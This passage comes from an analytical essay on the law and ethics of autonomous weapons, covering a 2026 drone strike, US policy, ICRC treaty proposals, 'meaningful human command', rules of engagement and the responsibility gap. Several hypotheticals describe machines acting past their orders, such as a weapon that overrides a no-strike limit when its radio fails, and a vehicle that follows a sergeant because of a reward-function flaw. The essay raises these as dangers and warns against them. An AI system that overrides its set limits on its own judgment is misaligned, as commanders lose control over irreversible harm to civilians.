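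A strike in Ukraine in July 2026 shows how a loose description of the target can make a launch unlawful. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), Russia sent drones that their operators could no longer control towards Zaporizhzhia. The developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, which had been identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all.

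Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target. This fits Wood's view, since we can condemn the people who chose that target profile without asking what the drone understood. A canister is military only when the enemy uses it for military purposes, and a sensor can't establish that by recognising its shape. The deaths came from a navigation error, so even perfect recognition might not have prevented them.

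### Where current rules put the judgement

American policy doesn't specify how much judgement a person must exercise. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a 2018 American government paper explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that this judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The radar mission would easily meet this standard. The day-long search of a town might meet it too, if senior officials thought the commander knew enough, because the standard sets no maximum time or area.

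The ICRC wants to replace that flexibility with fixed limits. It proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. For all others, the treaty would limit the type of target, the duration, the scale and the area. It would also allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require effective supervision. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Laurent Gisel, an ICRC legal expert, stressed that the organisation isn't seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a binding treaty with both bans in August 2026.

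The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 3, 2026) urges states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. Its title is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own legal paper, which holds that a person always makes the decision to attack. But the legal case for the ban requires only that nobody can foresee all the ways people may move, surrender or stop fighting after a launch, whether or not machines decide anything. A further, moral case is that a person who launches such a weapon never decides about the individual it kills.

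The ICRC's proposed ban would not stop machines from killing people. The ICRC would restrict but not ban weapons that target tanks, even though these weapons kill the crews. This distinction makes more sense as a rule about what a sensor can reliably establish, since a tank remains a military object even if its crew wants to surrender.

The strongest argument against the ban is that it would also prohibit Wood's drone, and an attacker left with only the bomb might kill ten civilians instead of three to five. But armies would use the drone in other attacks too. The ICRC points out that states first tried to restrict landmines, and that many later banned the anti-personnel kind because armies had used them far less carefully than the restrictions assumed. Which policy would save more lives depends on how often armies would use such drones instead of bombs and how often they would use them where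 they otherwise wouldn't have attacked, and nobody has good figures for either.

In November 2026 states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They agreed to start work towards international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries' opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous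 weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and it is undecided whether the text will be binding. For now, the decision does not change who has to judge an attack or when.

### From control to command

Debates at the United Nations long centred on "meaningful human control". Definitions vary, but most require a trained operator, a predictable and well-tested weapon, clear accountability, and enough time and information for someone to intervene. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that the United Nations expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They themselves think control is the wrong aim, because a radio link may fail and constant supervision removes the speed that makes autonomy useful.

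Their alternative comes from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them. The commander remains responsible for the mission.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary ground vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle reports this, detects that its message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves.

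That is sensible for an evacuation, and a good driver would have done the same. A weapon that behaved this way could be disastrous. If its orders forbade attacks within 200 metres of a clinic and its radio failed, it might conclude that its commander would have wanted the mortar destroyed despite the limit. Approval afterwards couldn't undo the strike. The order in the example is also unclear about whether the vehicle must wait for an answer after notifying the commander. For a weapon, at least, limits on force would have to be absolute, and it could use initiative only in matters such as choosing a route.

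Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, though a commander can develop confidence in one. They leave open how far a machine can understand a commander's intent in ethical situations. This is a large gap for a weapon, because the commander's intent is most useful when the written limits don't fit the situation, and those situations often require ethical judgment.

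### Rules of engagement for autonomous weapons

A state can limit autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty by using its rules of engagement, which already restrict weapons, places and targets. In the format of the Sanremo handbook, a new rule might read: "Forces may use autonomous weapons against SPECIFY targets, within SPECIFY area, for up to SPECIFY minutes, while SPECIFY officer can deactivate them." The radar commander would have a lawful order once headquarters filled in the blanks.

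Two other proposals take a similar approach to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Hepworth and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Kate Devitt for "advanced control directives", which set out beforehand what a system may do in various scenarios, much as patients can leave instructions about their medical treatment. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) proposes different thresholds for different tiers of deployment.

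Specific rules matter most where the general ones leave gaps. The American standing rules generally permit any weapon that nobody has restricted, so the same permission to attack could cover a rifle and a drone that searches all day, unless policy or another order limited the drone. Specific rules would also have to specify who may extend a mission and what the weapon does when it loses contact, for which a cautious default would be to stop attacking.

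States can adopt rules of engagement quickly, but they can loosen them just as quickly, as the United States did in 2025, and outsiders usually can't see the rules. A treaty would take years to agree, but a single minister couldn't quickly rewrite it.

These ways of placing judgement would require different training.

| Approach | When a person judges | What a commander would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
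| Directive 3000.09 | Whenever officials consider appropriate | What the weapon does well and badly, and in which conditions |
| The ICRC's limits | Before launch, then during supervision | How to assess a whole area, foresee changes and know when to stop the weapon |
| Meaningful human command | When setting the intent and limits, and when the machine reports back | How to give unambiguous orders, and how this particular machine interprets them |
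| Specific rules of engagement | When planners fill in the blanks, and before each launch | Why each limit exists, how to apply it and when to request a change |

Test results and lectures could meet much of what the directive requires. Meaningful human command would take far more time, because commanders and machines would have to train together in realistic exercises. Hepworth and colleagues warn that soldiers may see personality in a machine's quirks. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a flaw in its reward function, while the platoon starts to treat it like a loyal dog. A commander who thought a weapon was loyal might trust it in conditions where nobody had tested it.

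The Canadian method of adding ethical problems to field exercises would suit all four approaches. Twenty minutes into a simulated radar mission, the controllers could move a family next to one of the sites and see whether the commander notices and calls off the weapon. They could repeat it with the radio link down, so that only the limits he set before launch could protect the family. Officers usually learn to judge the situation in front of them, and this exercise would give them practice in anticipating how it might change.

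### Who answers for a mistake?

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause. He thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. But a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers couldn't predict and its commander can't control, so blaming either would be unfair, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but can't bear full responsibility themselves.

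Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make a chain of decisions before deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. But people can make those decisions without any of them being at fault. Chateigner thinks the responsibility is spread among designers, operators and policymakers, and would give named people specific duties.

A better answer to Sparrow is to judge the commander's decision to launch. If he could predict the weapon's behaviour well enough, he is responsible for the results he accepted, and if he couldn't, he is responsible for launching it anyway. Firing blind is already unlawful, and the ICRC compares it to using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain.

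That leaves deaths that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. Ordinary weapons cause these too, as when a shell with no defect goes astray, and it isn't obvious that someone deserves punishment for each one. A state can still investigate, compensate the family and withdraw the weapon, but it has to require somebody to do these things. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) separates traceability from accountability, and a perfect log of who pressed which button doesn't make anyone accountable if nobody has to explain the decision.

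### Is legal compliance the wrong question?

Elke Schwarz thinks debates about closing the gap have mostly missed what responsibility is. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. She takes being responsible to mean having a relationship with the people one's actions affect and being able to answer to them as human beings. Researchers on "responsible AI" mainly ask what a system must do to comply with the law. She worries that this focus weakens ethical thinking, because an army could meet every requirement while treating the people under its drones as data points. She would therefore rather ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future.

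Her objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks legal compliance is enough, because the radar commander could respect every limit while clearing the way for an unjust invasion. It also applies to the operators. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, who co-wrote the command proposal, and fellow editors Jessica Dorsey and Neil Renic ask whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices", and an officer who only fills in blanks on a form may not.

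The best reply is that somebody still has to ask about compliance, even though it is only one question among several. Armies already have these weapons, and refusing to discuss their lawful use would leave commanders with fewer limits and civilians with less protection. Asking about compliance doesn't always favour the weapons either. The ICRC calls for two bans at the end of a paper that is almost entirely about legal compliance.

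Schwarz's question is also harder to answer, since it requires a forecast of future wars. But a decision to buy the weapons relies on the same uncertain forecast, so parliaments and ministers should consider the question before they buy. Commanders need to answer the legal question before each launch.

The reply is weaker against the worry that militaries will loosen the limits once the weapon is in service. The ICRC already sees militaries widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons. A ministry that has certified a weapon to operate for thirty minutes over radar sites will already own it when someone proposes using it for a day over a town.
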